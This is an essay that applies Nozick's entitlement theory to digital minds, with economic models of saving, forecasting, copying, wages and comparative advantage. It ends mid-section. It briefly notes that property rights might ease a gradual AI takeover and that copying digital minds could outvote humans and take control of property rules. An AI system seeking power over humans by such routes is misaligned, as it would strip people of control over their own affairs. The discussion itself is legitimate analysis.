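# Could digital minds come to own most human property through voluntary exchange under the entitlement theory?

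## What is the entitlement theory, and what does it let digital minds do?

The entitlement theory, which the American philosopher Robert Nozick set out in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), holds that whether ownership is just depends on its history. If you got something legitimately from someone who owned it legitimately, it is yours, however much or little other people have. Nozick had human owners in mind, but suppose that some owners are digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers, and that they have moral status (their interests matter for their own sake) and act as economic agents. Under the theory, nobody may take human property to benefit digital minds, but digital minds may work, save and buy, and it isn't obvious what would stop them from buying most of what humans own.

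The case for taking the property rests on welfare. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) use "super-beneficiary" for a being that gains far more well-being from a given amount of resources than a human does, and they list nine ways a digital mind might become one. Some are speculative, such as having pleasures outside the human range, but others are mundane. A digital mind needs no food or heated house, so keeping it alive may take very few resources. In one of their illustrations, the energy that sustains one human for a month sustains ten digital minds for a year, or 120 times as much life for the same energy. A digital mind might also think thousands of times faster than a brain, and so experience thousands of years in one calendar year.

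If only total welfare counts, humans ought to give everything to super-beneficiaries, because almost any resource would do more good in their hands. Humans who were of no further use ought then to die. Shulman and Bostrom describe this implication of simple utilitarianism without endorsing it, and go on to look for a compromise. In *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from the 1974 book, Nozick had already imagined "utility monsters" who gain more from every sacrifice than the victims lose, and thought they were a problem for utilitarian theory. His own theory avoids that problem, though it may have a different one with them.

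### The three principles

Nozick, in *Distributive Justice*, prefers to talk about "holdings", the things that a person or other agent owns, because the word "distribution" suggests that somebody is handing things out. In a free society nobody is. The theory has three parts. A principle of acquisition covers how a thing that nobody owns can come to have an owner. A principle of transfer covers how holdings pass from one owner to another, by exchange or gift. A principle of rectification covers what to do when somebody has broken the first two. In a world without past injustice the first two would be enough, and Nozick states them as an inductive definition:

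1. Whoever acquires a holding in accordance with the principle of acquisition is entitled to it.
2. Whoever acquires a holding in accordance with the principle of transfer, from someone entitled to it, is entitled to it.
3. Nobody is entitled to a holding except by repeated applications of (1) and (2).

A distribution is just if everyone is entitled to what they hold under it. Nozick compares just transfers to valid rules of inference. Any conclusion reached from true premises by valid rules is true, however long the proof, and any distribution reached from a just one by just transfers is also just: "Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just." The transfers must actually have happened. A thief is not entitled to his victims' money merely because they could have given it to him.

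Nozick never states the principles in full. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick* gives the usual version, that people may acquire unowned things and exchange owned ones so long as nobody uses theft, force or fraud. That is probably a little too permissive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* discusses an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, in which one person's rolling pin rolls downhill into a neighbour's kitchen and the neighbour innocently mistakes it for one they had lost. No one has acted unjustly, but the pin surely still belongs to the first person. Ownership passes from one person to another only if the two deal with each other in some informed and voluntary way.

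Under the entitlement theory, people don't have to deserve what they own. A billionaire may leave a fortune to an idle son, and the son is entitled to it. So a digital mind would own what it earned as long as its customers owned their money and chose to pay, even if it did not deserve its talents or struggle to acquire them.

### Rights as side constraints

The three principles rest on a view about rights. Nozick opens his book by asserting that individuals have rights and that "there are things no person or group may do to them". He treats these rights as side constraints, which limit how anyone may pursue any goal, rather than as goals to promote as far as possible. On this view, if you can stop a killer from murdering three people only by killing a fourth, innocent person, you may not do it, even though more people will die and more rights will be violated.

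Nozick's reason is that people are separate. A patient may sensibly accept a painful treatment for better health later, because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. Utilitarians extend that reasoning to society as a whole, but Nozick replies that society consists of different individuals, and that to sacrifice one of them for another is to use that person. His argument still applies when the one who gains is a super-beneficiary. If a government seizes a woman's house and gives it to a digital mind that will get a thousand happy years out of the site, the woman has still lost her house, and the digital mind's gain doesn't compensate her, however large it is.

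The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Nozick offers suggestive material for side constraints but no compelling proof. It points out that a utilitarian need not believe in a social super-person. The utilitarian can say that it is rational to reduce burdens no matter who bears them, and that one person's trade-offs over a lifetime are a special case of this. Someone already drawn to the welfare argument for super-beneficiaries will therefore find a rival starting point in Nozick, one that a great many people share, but not a refutation.

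The constraint covers property because, for Nozick, owning a thing means having the right to decide what happens to it. Expropriation, the taking of a holding without its owner's consent, overrides the owner's decision. Nozick applies the same reasoning to redistributive taxes, and calls taxation of earnings "on a par with forced labor". The theory therefore forbids taxing humans to support digital minds and, provided that digital minds have the same rights, taxing digital minds to support humans.

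There is good reason to think that digital minds would have rights under Nozick's theory. His list of traits that might ground rights includes sentience, self-consciousness, rationality, free will, moral agency, having a soul, and the ability to guide one's life by an overall conception of it. Leaving the soul aside, none of these requires a biological body. It also wouldn't matter that somebody built the digital mind for a purpose, since Nozick holds that an existing person has claims even against creators who made that person in order to violate those claims.

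The ban on expropriation has two possible exceptions. The first is compensation. In an earlier chapter, on risk, Nozick allows some people to cross others' boundaries without consent as long as they pay for the loss, which rich digital minds could easily afford to do. But he also holds that prior agreement is the best way to find the right price, so parties who can negotiate must do so, and a buyer can normally negotiate with the owner of a house. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he has dropped the idea of compensation without consent by the chapter on distributive justice, where he treats the owner's consent as necessary whatever the payment. The second possible exception comes from his remark that side constraints might give way to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". Super-beneficiaries missing out on bliss doesn't sound like such a horror. Deleting billions of digital minds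 because there isn't enough hardware might, but Nozick gives no test for deciding.

### Historical and patterned principles

The entitlement theory is a historical principle: it judges a distribution by how it came about. Most of its rivals are patterned principles, which require holdings to match some measure such as need, equality or a minimum level. (Nozick at first uses "patterned" more narrowly and has a separate name, "end-result principles", for those that look only at who ends up with what. Later he lets the one word cover both, and that is the convenient usage here.)

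Suppose humans own 10 per cent of all property and digital minds own 90 per cent. Under a historical principle, whether this is just depends on how the digital minds acquired their share. It is unjust if they seized it at gunpoint, but may be entirely just if they bought it from willing sellers. If only the final shares mattered, the two cases would be equally just or equally unjust.

A rule that reserved a fixed fraction of wealth for humans would be patterned, and so would a guaranteed minimum income. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests 10 per cent as one possible minimum for the human share. Under that minimum, both worlds would be unjust if the human share fell to 9 per cent, whether or not any sale had been wrongful.

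### Chamberlain and his digital successor

Nozick's best-known argument against patterns uses the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain. The Fraser Institute's *How Liberty Upsets Patterns* (2023) retells it with the original figures. The argument starts from whatever distribution the reader thinks is just, called D1. Chamberlain signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from the price of each ticket to his home games. One million people come over the season, and he ends up with $250,000, more than anyone else has. This new distribution is D2. Everyone was entitled to their money under D1, and the fans chose to give some of theirs to Chamberlain for a game they valued more than the 25 cents. People who don't care for basketball still have what they had before. Nozick asks how D2 could be unjust if D1 was just and people moved from one to the other voluntarily.

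Suppose Chamberlain were instead a digital performer that a million people a season will pay 25 cents each to watch. It never retires or dies, so its money never passes to human heirs, and it can copy itself. A human star who lasts fifteen seasons at Chamberlain's rate takes in $3.75 million. One digital performer takes in $25 million over a hundred seasons. A hundred copies, each with its own million spectators a season, take in $2.5 billion over the same period.

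These sums are illustrative, and the last could easily be too high because copies compete with one another. Shulman and Bostrom expect that cheap copying could push digital workers' pay down towards the cost of running them. It is also unclear whether a copy is a new person or the same person running twice. If each copy is a new person, the $2.5 billion belongs to a hundred digital minds instead of one.

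Nozick's argument about Chamberlain applies equally to these ticket sales. Each spectator was entitled to the 25 cents, wanted to see the show, handed the money over freely, and got what the performer had promised, while third parties kept their shares. The argument depends only on these facts, not on the seller's lifespan or the number of other sellers of the same kind. Each sale is therefore just, and by the inductive definition the distribution after a billion such sales is as just as the one before the first.

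The two cases differ in where the money goes afterwards. Chamberlain's fortune stays among humans if he spends it with them or leaves it to them. The digital performer may spend its earnings on hardware that other digital minds make, or buy land and keep it for a thousand years. The three principles set no limit on how much property a long run of innocent sales can transfer. The only candidate for such a limit is the Lockean proviso, Nozick's condition that appropriating or accumulating things must not leave others below a baseline.

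A guarantee of basic needs would not stop the process. Nozick observes that even in a socialist society that meets everyone's needs, a performer could work after hours for people who want something extra. A digital performer could do this for many more hours than a human could.

### The scenario

Under the entitlement theory, the state may not give the woman's house to a digital mind, however much good the transfer would do. But if the digital mind offers a price and she accepts, the house changes hands and nobody has grounds for complaint. She may also give it away, which many theories of this kind would regard as generous and beyond her duty. Her right lets her alone decide what happens to the house, and it doesn't guarantee that the house will stay in human hands. The theory therefore forbids taking human property but permits buying it, even though both can leave digital minds owning the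 same property.

The scenario makes three assumptions to test how far purchase alone could go. The first is that digital minds can own things and make enforceable contracts. They can't at present. Under current law, as Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* describes it, AI systems are themselves property, and the companies that own them keep what they produce. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise predicts that digital people will have no legally protected rights by default. It says there is a case for granting them property and contract rights, but also a risk that some rights would make a gradual takeover easier. The scenario concerns what would follow if digital minds had these rights, not whether granting them would be wise.

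The second assumption is that courts and police enforce the law for humans and digital minds alike. The third is that nobody uses force or fraud, which rules out theft by hacking. Digital minds that copy themselves could also become the great majority of voters, and Shulman and Bostrom note that ordinary democratic principles would then give these minds control over transfer payments and the whole system of property rights. By Nozick's standards, a majority that votes itself other people's land is taking it, so the third assumption rules out such a vote too.

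Rectification might allow transfers that the human owners resist. If companies had forced digital minds with full rights to work for nothing, for example, those minds could have a claim to back pay. The scenario leaves out such debts so that digital minds get property from humans only by agreement.

Two different outcomes could follow. One is relative decline, a fall in the human share of all wealth. If humans own 100 units of wealth and digital minds own none, and later humans own 200 and digital minds own 1,800, the human share has dropped from 100 per cent to 10 per cent while human wealth has doubled. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* compares this kind of change to that of aristocrats who adapted to a world they no longer dominated, because humanity's relative influence could shrink to a very low level without individual humans being worse off.

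Dispossession is a loss of holdings so great that people can no longer secure what they need from what they own or earn. It can happen even when the total looks good, since the 200 units might belong to a few thousand families while everyone else has sold everything and cannot find work that pays enough to live on. Most people would regard the two outcomes very differently, but the three principles treat them alike. If every sale satisfied those principles, a person who has sold everything and has nothing left has no claim against the buyers unless the proviso supplies one.

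## How could digital minds come to own most things without taking any?

The human share of total wealth can fall even if no human ever sells anything to a digital mind. Suppose a digital mind saves its pay and builds a server farm, while its human neighbour spends everything she earns. She still owns everything she owned before, but total wealth has grown, so her share of it is smaller. A sale at the market price doesn't change anyone's share by itself. If she sells her $300,000 house to the digital mind, she has $300,000 in cash instead. Her share falls if she then spends the money, or if the house later gains value faster than whatever she bought instead. The human share therefore depends on how fast each group's wealth grows after it has paid for its own consumption.

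In a simple example, humans start with 99 of 100 units of wealth and digital minds with 1. After spending, human wealth grows at 4 per cent a year and digital wealth at 10 per cent (both continuous rates). The ratio of digital to human wealth starts at 1/99 and grows at the difference between the two rates, 6 per cent a year. The shares are equal after about 77 years (ln(99)/0.06). By then human wealth is about 21 times its starting level, and each group owns roughly 2,100 units. After about 153 years the ratio is 99 to 1 and the human share is 1 per cent, although humans own about 460 times as much as at the start.

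If digital minds began with 0.01 units instead of 1, equal shares would come only about 77 years later. The gap between the growth rates matters more than starting wealth. If the gap were 1 percentage point instead of 6, equal shares would take 460 years.

These rates are illustrative, and they would change as the shares owned by humans and digital minds changed. In this example, the whole economy grows at about 4.1 per cent a year when digital minds own 1 per cent of everything, but it has to grow at nearly 10 per cent when they own nearly everything. An economy full of digital workers might grow that fast. If it can't, returns will fall as capital accumulates, and the gap between the growth of digital minds' wealth and that of humans could narrow or close. The example depends on that gap lasting, and digital minds might maintain it by earning more, saving more, predicting better or copying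 themselves.

### Earning more

Digital minds start with little or no property, so their first wealth has to come from pay. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) sketches an "upload", a working software copy of a human brain, that thinks and moves about 260 times as fast as a person. It could finish a forty-year career in eight weeks. If customers paid it the human rate for each piece of work, a job that pays a person $50,000 a year would earn it $13 million a year. It could charge that much only while workers like it were scarce.

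Human wages may rise before they fall. In the growth model in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, computers at first do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage. This makes the remaining human work more valuable, so wages rise. Later, computers do most jobs, and wages can fall. If they do, humans who waited until then to start saving will have missed the period of higher wages.

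High pay isn't enough to shift ownership, though. An agent that earns $13 million in a year and spends it all ends the year no richer. Pay also matters less as wealth accumulates. In the example above, one unit of yearly savings from pay would double the digital minds' wealth in the first year, but it would add only about 0.05 per cent once they owned 2,100 units. Pay can give digital minds their initial wealth, but a gap that lasts for a century has to come mostly from what they do with the money.

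### Saving more

Economists have studied what happens when some people save more than others since Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). The key quantity is the discount rate, which is how fast a family's concern for its own well-being shrinks with delay. A family with a discount rate of 3 per cent values well-being a year from now about 3 per cent less than the same well-being today. If capital pays 5 per cent a year, waiting is worth it, so the family saves and its spending rises over time, but if capital pays 1 per cent, the family would rather spend now and runs down its wealth.

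Ramsey asked what a society of such families would look like once it had settled down. He assumed that the families live for ever and differ in their discount rates, that some finite income gives a person the maximum possible well-being ("bliss"), and that nobody can survive below some lower income. A family whose discount rate is below the interest rate must already have reached bliss, because otherwise it would still be increasing its spending. A family whose discount rate is above the interest rate must be down to the minimum, because otherwise it would still be cutting back. Society therefore splits into "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level", a claim known as Ramsey's conjecture.

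The argument describes a steady state without proving that society would reach it. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, gave this steady state its modern form. He added a rule that no household may borrow, and proved that there is exactly one steady state, in which the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages. The ban on borrowing protects the less patient households. Bewley proved in 1982 that if households can borrow against all their future wages, all but the most patient end up consuming nothing.

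Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, prove the stronger claim that the economy actually gets there. Whatever the initial distribution of capital, there is a finite date after which the most patient household owns all of it. They assume the following:

- A fixed, finite number of households live for ever, and no new ones arrive.
- Each household supplies the same constant amount of labour and has a constant discount rate, and one household has a lower rate than all the others.
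- Nobody can borrow, nobody can influence prices, and everybody foresees all future prices correctly.
- The return on capital falls as capital accumulates.

Suppose the most patient household has a discount rate of 2 per cent and the next has 3 per cent. As long as capital pays more than 2 per cent after wear and tear, the first household keeps saving, which pushes the return down until it settles at 2 per cent. That return is too low to make waiting worthwhile for the second household, so it spends its capital until none remains and then spends exactly its wage.

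The most patient household doesn't need to start rich, earn more or invest more cleverly. Every household in this model earns the same return at each moment, and a household with a discount rate of 2 per cent will end up with all the capital even if the next lowest rate is 2.01 per cent. Mitra and Sorger prove only that this happens by some finite date, which could be ten thousand years away. If the most patient household is a digital mind, all the other digital minds lose their capital along with the humans, and if it is a human family, the human share rises to 100 per cent.

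The result also depends on how time is modeled. Mitra and Sorger treat time as continuous, whereas Becker divided it into periods, and with periods the stronger claim can fail. In one example, the most patient household's capital returns to zero again and again. Mitra and Sorger don't regard either treatment as the right one, and they warn against intuitive explanations that ignore the difference. It seems safest to take the theorem as showing that patient owners tend to accumulate capital, not as a forecast.

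Real data show some sign of that tendency. Kreiner, Lassen and colleagues (2019) measured the patience of a large sample of middle-aged Danes in experiments with real money and compared it with official records of their wealth. More patient people ranked higher in the wealth distribution, and a large association remained after controls for education, income, parental wealth and many other factors. Still, no patient family has come to own most of Denmark. Death may be part of the reason. In the model in *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth* (Andolfatto and Redekop, 1998), some people die in each period and leave their wealth to heirs whose patience is random. A patient person's heir may be impatient, so wealth never becomes completely concentrated.

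A digital mind that doesn't die, or that leaves its property to an exact copy, would avoid that leak. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell argues that the shocks that used to break up human fortunes could also disappear if AI lets the rich live for ever or control what happens to their wealth after death. Once capital can fully replace labour, he expects nearly everything to go eventually to those who are richest at the transition or their heirs, and more precisely to those among them who save most and invest for long-run returns. In the scenario considered here, the richest at the transition are humans, so digital minds would have to build up some capital while their work still paid well enough to save from. Otherwise, Trammell's prediction implies that nearly everything would eventually go to humans.

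Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, drop the assumption of a fixed population. In their model, new agents keep arriving with no property, and they too live for ever. When capital and labour are substitutes and people's preferences have a standard mathematical form, they find a single long-run equilibrium, in which either the most patient agents own all the capital, as Ramsey thought, or less patient agents own some of it too. A plausible explanation for the second outcome is that patient newcomers have to build up their capital from nothing, so capital stays scarcer and its return higher, perhaps high enough for less patient agents to find saving worthwhile.

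New digital minds would often be entrants of this kind. If so, a steady stream of them might keep less patient humans from losing all their capital, though the humans could still end up with very little. Bouché and Pakhnin also show that public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can move the economy from the first form to the second, but Nozick likens taxing wages to forced labour.

This matters to humans only if digital minds would be the more patient group. They might be, because they would expect to live longer, but their speed is a reason for doubt. Hanson points out that interest rates would seem lower to a fast upload, which makes investing less attractive. At 260 times human speed, a return of 5 per cent a year is only about 0.02 per cent per experienced year. An upload that discounted its future by even 1 per cent per experienced year would spend its money long before the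 return arrived. Hanson adds that if fast uploads can also make wealth grow faster, market interest rates should rise, and slower individuals would then be much more tempted to save. If so, humans could save more than digital minds.

But a digital mind need not always run fast. It might work at high speed for a month and then store itself for fifty years, consuming almost nothing while its investments grow. Only a few digital minds need to be patient for the group's wealth to grow faster than humans' wealth, because those that spend heavily soon own too little to affect the group's growth rate.

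### Predicting better

Suppose everybody saves the same fraction of their wealth but some people forecast better than others. Wealth will then tend to move to the better forecasters, because a trade based on a mistaken belief is, on average, a good trade for someone who knows better. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, work through a simple case. In each round, one of two events, A or B, occurs. Traders divide the wealth they don't consume between an asset that pays out if A occurs and one that pays out if B occurs. With the preferences that Blume and Easley assume, a trader who thinks A has a 60 per cent chance invests 60 per cent of that wealth in the first asset. The price of each asset is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

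Suppose the true chance of A is 60 per cent. Digital minds know this, but humans think it is 50 per cent. The ratio of digital to human wealth is multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 when A occurs and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 when B occurs. Its logarithm grows by an average of 0.6 × ln(1.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.8), or about 0.02, per round. If humans started with 99 times as much wealth, digital minds would typically catch up after about 230 rounds. If humans thought the chance was 55 per cent, halving their error, it would take about 900 rounds.

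Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a "survival index":

survival index = log(discount factor) − average forecasting error

The discount factor is the weight a trader gives to the next round relative to this one, so more patient traders have a higher one. The error, a measure from information theory, is the 0.02 per round by which humans fall behind in the case above. Traders whose index is below the highest in the market eventually have their consumption shrink to nothing. Better forecasters therefore absorb the wealth of equally patient but worse forecasters, though patience can make up for bad forecasts. If humans in the same example consume 2 per cent of their wealth per round and digital minds consume 4 per cent, the humans gain about 0.0206 per round from saving more and lose about 0.0201 from bad forecasts, so they would very slowly absorb the digital minds' wealth.

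Humans could lose out to faster learners even if they eventually learn the truth. Blume and Easley consider traders who all update their beliefs correctly and all reach the right answer, but some have more unknown quantities to estimate. Those traders learn more slowly and lose out to the others. This could matter a good deal if digital minds learn more quickly than humans from the same data.

The results require a finite number of traders, total resources that stay within fixed bounds, and a complete market, meaning one in which people can trade claims on every possible future event. Under those conditions, willingness to take risks makes no difference to who survives. But *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that incomplete markets can fail to select for better forecasters. Massari, who drops the assumption of finitely many traders, finds cases in which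 the market selects against traders with correct beliefs. Real markets are incomplete, since nobody can buy a claim on every event and most people can't sell their future wages.

A more practical limit is that better prediction is dangerous mainly to humans who trade against digital minds, and humans don't have to bet on their own opinions. In the two-event example, a human who divides her money in proportion to market prices keeps the same share of wealth whichever event occurs. If all humans did this, the digital minds' forecasts alone would set the prices, at 60 per cent for A, and the human share would stay at 99 per cent as long as both groups saved equally. In practice, the forecasters would probably keep some advantage to cover the cost of making good forecasts.

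### Multiplying by copying

Raising new human workers takes decades, but uploads could add trained adults as fast as factories can make the hardware. Hanson describes an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether there are more lawyers like her. If somebody offers to pay for a copy, she agrees if she thinks the copy could expect to earn enough to make its life worth living. The copy might even borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its wages. As long as lawyers' pay stays above the minimum she would accept for a copy, she has no reason to stop making them.

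If each copy saved something, copying would multiply digital minds' total savings, much as it multiplied the digital performer's ticket money. New copies could borrow from older ones, which would keep the interest within the group. But each copy of a digital lawyer adds to the supply of lawyers, and Hanson expects even a few uploads of this sort to drive lawyers' pay down to nearly the lowest amount any of them will accept.

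### If copies compete, who gets the gains?

That fall in pay raises a serious objection to the whole scenario. Digital minds might do almost all the work and still own almost nothing, while the gains go to the owners of the computers, factories and loans, who at the start are human. Shulman and Bostrom expect much the same pressure on digital workers' pay, and Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that sustaining an artificial worker would probably cost less than keeping a human alive.

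In an interview for Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans*, Hanson says the pay of an "em", his later word for an upload, falls to the sum of three parts. These are the cost of renting and running the hardware, the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. If hardware costs $1,000 a year and training costs $1 million a year spread over 10,000 copies, pay is $1,100 a year plus the extra. The first two parts go to whoever supplied the hardware and training, so the em can save only from the extra.

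Much depends on how far an em's wages exceed its costs. Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), a review of Hanson's book of that name, asks whether wages "somewhat close to subsistence" means 50 per cent above it or 1 per cent, and reads Hanson as hinting at 50. An em paid 50 per cent above its costs could save a third of its pay, while one paid 1 per cent above could save about a hundredth. Both could accumulate capital, but the second would do so much more slowly and could lose everything in one bad month.

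Humans would do well in such an economy if they owned enough of it. A post on Econlib (2011) reports that Hanson agreed in conversation that wages would fall to subsistence for humans and robots alike, but that humans would consume much more than that because they would own land, capital and vast numbers of robots. Owning the robots doesn't fit the scenario considered here, because digital minds own themselves, but humans could still own the hardware and the loans. According to Hanson's 1994 essay, if people hold a broad mix of assets, including shares in firms that lend to uploads, and a large enough part of upload wages goes to repaying the loans, most humans get richer even though their own wages fall, and they could stop working altogether.

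Yet Hanson tells readers who don't want to be copied many times to get used to the idea that their descendants will be "a declining fraction of total wealth and population", a rich but marginal lineage. He argues that because uploads can buy copies directly, selection favors the lineages that get the highest long-run return on everything they spend, whether on copies, skills or rest. Lineages that are reluctant to copy lose ground, and so do those that copy for its own sake, because the extra copies don't pay for themselves. The remaining population consists of careful investors who have given up any luxury that doesn't make them more productive.

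A lineage can't invest what it doesn't have, so this seems to leave unexplained how digital minds would get the money to invest. Even if most of them are paid little, some could still save, in at least four ways.

Hanson suggests that if an upload has a rare skill, its family of copies could decide centrally how many copies to make, as a software company decides its prices, and so keep its pay well above cost. The first few dozen uploads might be especially well placed, because they would have more experience and a proven record by the time competitors arrived.

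An upload can also pay off the loan on its own computer. If competition then pushes pay down to cost, uploads that rent their computers will have nothing left after rent, but an upload that owns its computer will keep that money and earn roughly the normal return on the machine.

Digital minds could also come to own more because they need less money to stay alive. Suppose a digital mind and a human each have $50,000 in investments that return 6 per cent, or $3,000 a year, and neither can find paid work. The digital mind needs $1,000 a year to run, so it reinvests $2,000, and its wealth grows by 4 per cent. The human needs $20,000 a year and runs out of money in under three years. If she had $5 million and the same needs, her wealth would grow by 5.6 per cent a year. Low living costs therefore give digital minds an advantage mainly over humans with modest savings.

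Finally, digital minds' share of wealth can grow even if the typical digital mind owns nothing. If 999 lineages own nothing and the thousandth owns one unit of wealth that grows at 10 per cent a year, the total wealth of digital minds grows at the same rate. The objection shows that most digital minds could be poor, and that gains might go to human owners for a long time. But it would rule out digital minds coming to own most property only if competition left every lineage with nothing to save, which would require a more perfect market than even Hanson supposes.

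### How humans could keep pace

Humans can claim part of the growth by owning a part of everything. An index fund does this cheaply by holding shares in all the companies in a market, in proportion to their value, so its owner needs no skill at picking companies. The LessWrong forum post *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain at the end of the French revolution?* argues that ordinary investors already gain almost nothing by trading against sophisticated firms, and that they can get good average returns just by diversifying and holding their investments. More AI in the markets would strengthen the case for doing so.

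Fortunes that earn the same rate of return grow at the same rate only if their owners also spend the same fraction of their wealth. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses an argument that the distribution of wealth would stay roughly fixed because AI advisers of about equal quality would give everyone the same return. But in Mitra and Sorger's model, all households earn the same return and one still ends up with everything.

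Return to the example with 99 units and 1, and suppose that both groups earn 11 per cent on the same index fund. Human wealth grows at 4 per cent because humans spend 7 per cent of it each year, while digital minds spend 1 per cent. If humans cut their spending to 3 per cent, their wealth would grow at 8 per cent, and equal shares would come after about 230 years instead of 77. If they cut it to 1 per cent, their share would never fall. That would be a hard change at first, since it means living on a seventh of what they used to spend. After about 32 years, however, they would be spending more in absolute terms than if they had never cut back, because 1 per cent of a much larger fortune is more than 7 per cent of a smaller one. (This again supposes that returns hold up when everybody saves.)

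Investing early helps enormously if returns are high. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which everyone receives an income of $50,000 and investments grow a thousandfold in the first year. Somebody who invests half of that income has $25 million at the start of the second year, while friends who spent everything have only their next $50,000. The thousandfold return is deliberately exaggerated, but even at ordinary rates the earliest savings have the longest time to grow.

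This defence could fail in several ways. An index fund can hold only what is for sale. If digital minds keep their best businesses private, or lend mostly to their own copies, even the most broadly diversified humans will earn less than digital minds do. Hanson raised a version of this problem in 1994. He wrote that people would need new financial institutions, such as ones that let them trade part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds, but he doubted that everyone would use them. Under the entitlement theory, nobody may force people to use these institutions or force digital minds to sell shares in their firms.

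Inheritance can also reduce the human share. Dividing a fortune among four children keeps it all in human hands, but four households cost more to feed than one, and a few spendthrift generations can use up what an earlier one saved. A family could guard against this by putting its wealth in a trust that lets heirs spend only 1 per cent a year. The theory permits this because owners may decide on what terms to give their property away. People with nothing to invest can't protect themselves this way, and they can't start saving if wages have already fallen below what it costs to keep a human alive.

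## Would humans become poor, or only own a smaller share?

In the earlier example, the human share falls from 99 per cent to 1 per cent over 153 years, yet humans end up about 460 times as rich. The economics writer Matthew Barnett distinguishes relative wealth, the fraction of the world's resources that a group controls, from absolute wealth, which determines its standard of living. He expects a huge population of AI workers to raise the absolute wealth of the humans who are alive when it arrives, even as their relative wealth falls. More workers bring more inventions, larger markets and more trading partners, and standard economic models generally find that population growth benefits the people already there, especially those who own capital.

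In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse, perhaps below the cost of keeping a person alive, but still leave most people vastly better off. They call a tenfold rise in output a very conservative estimate. If US tax revenue rose in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. They compare this to Qatar, where citizens make up about 6 per cent of the workforce and live very well while migrants do most of the work.

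Barnett and his co-authors run a company that aims to bring full automation about as soon as possible, so they have a stake in this forecast. More importantly, much of the forecast depends on taxes and welfare payments, which the entitlement theory rules out. It also assumes that AIs work for humans, whereas the digital minds in this scenario keep their own earnings. Barnett and his colleagues concede that people who own almost nothing before automation could live dreary lives or even starve if they had only their wages. They think this risk is small in rich democracies because those countries redistribute so much. Without redistribution, their argument applies only to humans who own capital.

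### The landowners who fell behind

Europe's landed aristocracy is the usual precedent for a class that kept its property but lost its dominance. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small class of landowners held most of the capital in almost every society. Within a century or two, industrialists had overtaken them. Revolutionaries seized the land in some countries, but in many others the landowners kept what they had, and their share shrank because factories, canals and railways were mostly new wealth. Some landowners profited from the change by investing in industry.

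Landlords fell behind manufacturers in wealth partly because they couldn't tell what their land was worth to a manufacturer. A landlord who understood farming knew roughly what rent a farmer could afford, but a factory owner knew much better than the landlord what a factory on the same site would earn. The factory owner could therefore pay the going price and keep the difference. Humans who sell land to digital minds would probably be in the landlord's position.

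The precedent is less comforting for people who own no land. Landless labourers' living standards eventually rose in the nineteenth century because factories needed their labour. Digital minds that can do all human work would not need human labour. Industrialists were also few and ate the same food as everyone else, so they never became a second population bidding for farmland for purposes other than feeding people.

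### Why gains from trade don't guarantee a living wage

Optimists about wages often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties both gain from trade if each specialises in what it can make while giving up less of other goods than the other party would. Suppose a digital mind can write 1,000 pages of software in an hour or cook 10 meals, while a human can write one page or cook one meal. The digital mind is better at both, but it gives up 100 pages of software for every meal it cooks, while the human gives up only one. If they trade at 50 pages per meal, the human gets 50 pages for an hour's work instead of one, and the digital mind gives up 50 pages for a meal instead of 100.

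Comparative advantage implies that humans will have some work to do however capable digital minds become. *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* similarly argues that humans won't be replaced as horses were, because humans are far from perfect substitutes for AIs and can specialise. But it concedes that comparative advantage does not prove the work will pay enough to eat.

The price of 50 pages per meal depends on the digital mind's hours being scarce. A comment on *What About the Horses* observes that engines replaced horses largely because factories could mass-produce engines, whereas textbook examples of comparative advantage hold the number of workers fixed. Suppose anyone can hire another digital mind for 50 cents an hour, which covers its hardware and electricity. It cooks ten meals an hour, so nobody will pay a human more than 5 cents to cook one. A human who cooks one meal an hour then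 earns 5 cents an hour, or 40 cents in an eight-hour day. She still has a comparative advantage in cooking, since writing software would earn her a twentieth of a cent an hour. Epoch AI points out that comparative advantage is consistent with arbitrarily low wages. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* adds that people still keep horses, mainly for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car.

She might be able to live on 40 cents a day if everything she bought became cheap too. Having her dinner cooked now costs 5 cents, and software costs almost nothing. But growing the ingredients takes land and energy, which may not get cheaper.

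The gains from trade are also gains compared with not trading. A woman who owns her farm can turn down every offer and live off the farm, but a tenant doesn't have that option. If her landlord charges her $500 a month for a plot and a digital mind offers $5,000, the landlord and the digital mind both gain from their deal and the tenant loses her home. The economist Noah Smith defends the argument from comparative advantage but allows a similar exception. According to *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, he accepts that full employment could break down if humans had to compete with AIs for a scarce resource such as energy.

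### Korinek's model

The economist Anton Korinek modelled that competition in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018). The model is named after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that a population grows until it reaches the limit of the resources that support it.

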